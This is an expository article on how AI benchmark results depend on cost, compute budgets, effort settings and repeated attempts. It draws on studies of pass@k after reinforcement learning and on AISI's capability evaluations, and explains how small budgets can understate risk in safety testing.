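Reporting cost helps researchers tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from more attempts, even when the expense itself doesn't matter. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by retesting three elaborate systems that had reported leading scores on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced along with the pass@k estimator. LDB debugs its programs, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

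They compared these systems with three much simpler strategies, each of which ran the program on the example tests in the problem statement and tried again if it failed:

- Retry called the same model up to five times at temperature 0.
- Warming did the same but raised the temperature gradually to 0.5, so that later attempts would differ more.
- Escalation started with a small, cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

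The best of the elaborate systems was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. None of the papers behind the three systems had reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its own agent with these baselines. Readers had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that repeated attempts alone could match.

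This result depends on having tests to run. The system uses the example tests to determine when to stop, without access to the hidden tests that determine the score. Most questions outside programming have no similar tests. HumanEval's problems are also short, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging and reflection might help more on harder software tasks.

They recommend plotting accuracy against cost. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. Neither o3 result on ARC-AGI is still on the frontier, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview beats the six-sample run on both cost and accuracy, and GPT-5.2 Pro beats the 1,024-sample run on both.

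The frontier also includes mixtures of systems, so Kapoor and colleagues draw it with straight lines between neighbouring points. For example, using a coin toss to send each ARC-AGI task to either Gemini 3 Flash Preview or GPT-5.2 Pro would give an expected score of 87.6% for about $5.91 per task. That matches o3's best score at less than a seven-hundredth of the cost, without any new method. A new system has to lie above such a line to be worth choosing for its accuracy and cost.

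The best unit for the cost axis depends on who will use the results. Kapoor and colleagues argue that customers need costs in dollars at current prices, because a price cut is a real improvement for them. Technical substitutes for price can mislead customers. The French developer Mistral plotted its models by active parameters (the part of a network that works on each token), which made Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for it. Dollars are a poor unit for researchers comparing models, because prices change and large companies get discounts. ARC Prize would not have had to revise its figures if it had used tokens, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

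Reporting scores and costs together is practical. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) did so for nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost a total of about $40,000. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

### Single attempts also need a price

Effort settings like those of o3-mini can greatly change a single-attempt score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort settings. The model's score on the firm's combined index of benchmarks rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, while its output rose 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million.

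An eight-point range is enough to change the ranking. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 led the index with 66, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 63 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. At its lowest setting, it would have trailed both. The last step up in effort raised its score by only one point, from 65 to 66, but increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

These costs depend on the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than its predecessor because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, even though Anthropic had cut its charge for rereading stored input by 75%.

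In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, so a tester can't assume the most expensive setting will give the best score. The comparisons covered only three models, and "high" effort for the two Claude models meant just 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the finding may not hold for newer models with larger budgets.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the score

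The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed the alternatives in July 2026. METR treated an agent's score as a function of the money, tokens or time the tester uses, and considered which points on that curve to report.

A tester can fix the budget and compare scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does this with 68 unsolved mathematics problems, each of which a system must prove or disprove within a set budget. The method works well when scores level off at a modest cost, but if they keep rising, which model scores highest can depend on the budget the tester picks.

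The reverse approach is to fix a target score and compare the cost of reaching it with each model. This works well for tracking falling prices, and it would have shown how quickly o3's ARC-AGI score became affordable. But it gives no finite cost for a model that never reaches the target, and it can understate the value of a new model whose main advantage is solving problems that older models could not solve at any price.

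A related measure, cost-of-pass, divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.50, while one that costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $1.25. The cheaper model does better on this measure, which assumes the user can recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears. If checking each answer takes an expert ten minutes, the more reliable model is probably the better buy.

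Testing a model at several budgets lets readers find its score at a given cost or the cost of reaching a given score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects the results for the same model at different reasoning levels. It shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so o3's 87.5% does not appear. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the score was missing when ARC Prize updated the chart in 2025.

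## What extra attempts reveal about capability and risk

A customer who asks a question once cares most about the single-attempt score. Researchers who study training and evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities often care more about what a model can do in many attempts, and they tend to use pass@k, which gives credit if any of k answers is right.

### Whether training adds new abilities

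Developers turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of response that earned a reward more likely. This training raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

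*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both versions of each model got the same prompts, temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

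Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because rare successes count for much more at large k. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one question from 40% to 80% and lowers its chance on another from 1% to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 20.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success, so losing that 1% lowers average pass@256 from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw roughly this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of questions the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

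They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved, given enough samples. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the score at both small and large k.

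One objection is that large k rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess completely at random, but in a thousand attempts flawed reasoning has many chances to produce the right number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove these lucky answers with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which gives credit only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller AI model to check each chain of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model now led at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because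 that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier mathematics sets the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, possibly because its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for its group and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average result is

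sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues agree that training makes good responses more common. The dispute is about questions on which the base model almost never reasons soundly, where p is near zero and training has little to reinforce.

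Lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern either. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that their models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case for the base model. These samples are small. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

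Another response is to avoid very large k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that more would reward repeated guessing and blur the differences between models. But the choice of k can determine which model scores higher. In the paper's tests of four small models on six benchmarks, standard reinforcement learning beat the base model at k = 32 in all 24 comparisons. Those figures give no sign that base models might lead at k = 256.

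The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that common training methods often cause models of up to 32 billion parameters to lose some rare successes. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning must do so. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, accept the finding and try to fix the problem by penalising wrong answers more heavily than they reward right ones, and by rewarding rare correct answers more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

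### Having the right answer and finding it

A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is not much use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Yue and colleagues accept this, but they chose pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability. They avoided voting and best-of-n because these methods can fail to select a correct answer.

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, found that this selection gap widened because the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising over thousands of samples, while the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or reward models stopped improving after several hundred. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a growing gap. When a model's correct solutions vary enough in length and style, the advantage of methods that use verification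 over those that don't grows with the compute budget.

The more attempts a checker grades, the more accurate it has to be. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability p, the chance that it accepts at least one of N independent wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)^N. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured p for the AI judge that graded their Humanity's Last Exam answers. The judge accepted 1 of 2,186 answers that two stronger models agreed were wrong, or about 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 0.5% in 10 wrong answers and 5% in 100. At the upper end of their margin of error, 0.26%, the chance in 100 would be 23%. The judge also rejected 12% of correct answers.

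### Users who need every attempt to work

A company whose agents serve customers needs them to work every time, so it cares about pass^k rather than pass@k. The training that Yue and colleagues criticised may be what this company wants. Raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 90% increases the chance of eight successes in a row from 0.4% to 43%, while losing a task that worked 1% of the time barely lowers pass^k.

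For tasks that a model had solved in at least two runs, McFadyen and colleagues measured how often it solved them. Newer models were more consistent on five of six benchmarks, the exception being HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

### Why safety evaluators want many attempts

People who want to misuse a model can try again when it fails, and for some purposes they need only one success. A model with a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An evaluator who reported only the 5% might give false assurance.

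An average of 5% across many tasks is harder to interpret. The model might have a 5% chance of completing each task, in which case retrying helps a lot, or it might always complete one task in twenty and never complete the rest, in which case retrying is useless. An evaluator can find out which is closer to the truth only by running the model on each task repeatedly.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied the effect of larger budgets and repeated attempts. They tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model got five runs per task in each of two conditions:

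- With feedback, the software told the model whether each submission was correct, and ended the run when one was. On HealthBench, it reported a partial score.
- Without feedback, the model learned only that its answer had been saved.

A run could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and make up to 999 submissions. The software summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and stopped a run if the model kept submitting the same answer. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in points on that benchmark's own scale.

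| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget, tokens | Gain beyond usual budget | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from resubmitting, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
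| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is weak evidence about whether compute matters for software, because testers already allow so much of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports in its summary that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a test where longer runs don't help, since its budget rose more than 600-fold.

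Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The models had to answer the exam's expert questions without tools, so they had little way to check their work. When told that an answer was wrong, they could rule it out and try another. Feedback added less on software tasks, where the models could run their code.

The gain without feedback is still a generous estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, particularly HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because models kept their correct solutions.

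The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems. The gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two extra problems solved, and the reported margin is ±11.0 points. Some of these public problems may also have been in newer models' training data. The margin for Humanity's Last Exam is nearly as wide relative to the gain, at ±10.4 points.

A large token budget is sometimes better used on one long attempt than on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs using the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who adds attempts but keeps each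 one short could underestimate what these models can do.

Splitting the budget seemed to help most on HealthBench, where the score rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, but errors by the AI judge may have inflated this figure. Those errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. They do in an average, but this measure counts a task as solved if any of ten runs scores above 0.38. If the judge's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a response that deserved 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such responses would pass 92% of the time. The errors clustered by question, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

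The clearest evidence of false assurance comes from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which success is easy to verify. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one set only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimated the length of task each model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can also understate the pace of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

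### Rules for choosing the budget

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued in a June 2026 essay that developers should replace single scores with curves of performance against test-time compute. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* summarises his reasoning that a model's capability now depends on the compute it may use, and that safety evaluations therefore do too. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposed accounting for "realistic high-compute use" in updated preparedness frameworks, the policies by which developers decide what safety tests and precautions a model needs.

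The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think shows why the compute used in testing matters for safety policy. Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that uses more compute per question. Critics objected that it had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A developer could reasonably skip a second card for a mode that only gives more compute to a model it has already tested, but only if the original tests used a comparable amount of compute. Outsiders can't judge whether they did unless the developer publishes the figures.

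Developers often don't report a model's token budget or how many submissions it could make. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 papers, launch posts, leaderboards and other sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 gave no token budget and 28 gave no submission limit. Google's launch post for Deep Think gave no token budget for its Humanity's Last Exam score.

Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers of models that pose systemic risk should minimise the chance of underestimating what a model can do. The code lists test-time compute among the things they can adjust. Their elicitation efforts should at least match what relevant misusers could realistically achieve, and should reflect how people are expected to use the model. The code doesn't set a number of attempts or tokens, so developers have to decide what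 is realistic.

Tests with enormous budgets can overstate the risk if few misusers could afford to spend as much. This is a fair concern about the larger o3 run on ARC-AGI, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, but a much weaker one about AISI's cybersecurity tests. McFadyen and colleagues list cost limits of $60 for tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens and about $80 for those with up to 100 million. Prices also tend to fall, so a budget that is out of reach when a developer releases a model may be affordable a year or two later, while people are still using it.

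The objection has more force against perfect feedback. Someone writing a program can run it to see whether it works, but someone asking an open-ended expert question usually has no one to confirm the answer. The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a poor estimate of what a misuser working alone could achieve on similar questions. Real attempts can also waste materials or increase the risk of getting caught, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

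Evaluators can deal with much of this by reporting results at small and large budgets, with and without feedback. Small budgets show what people with few resources could easily do, and large budgets show what a well-funded group might manage. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A low score is more reassuring once it has stopped rising as the budget grows, although different tools or a better way of organising the work might raise it again.
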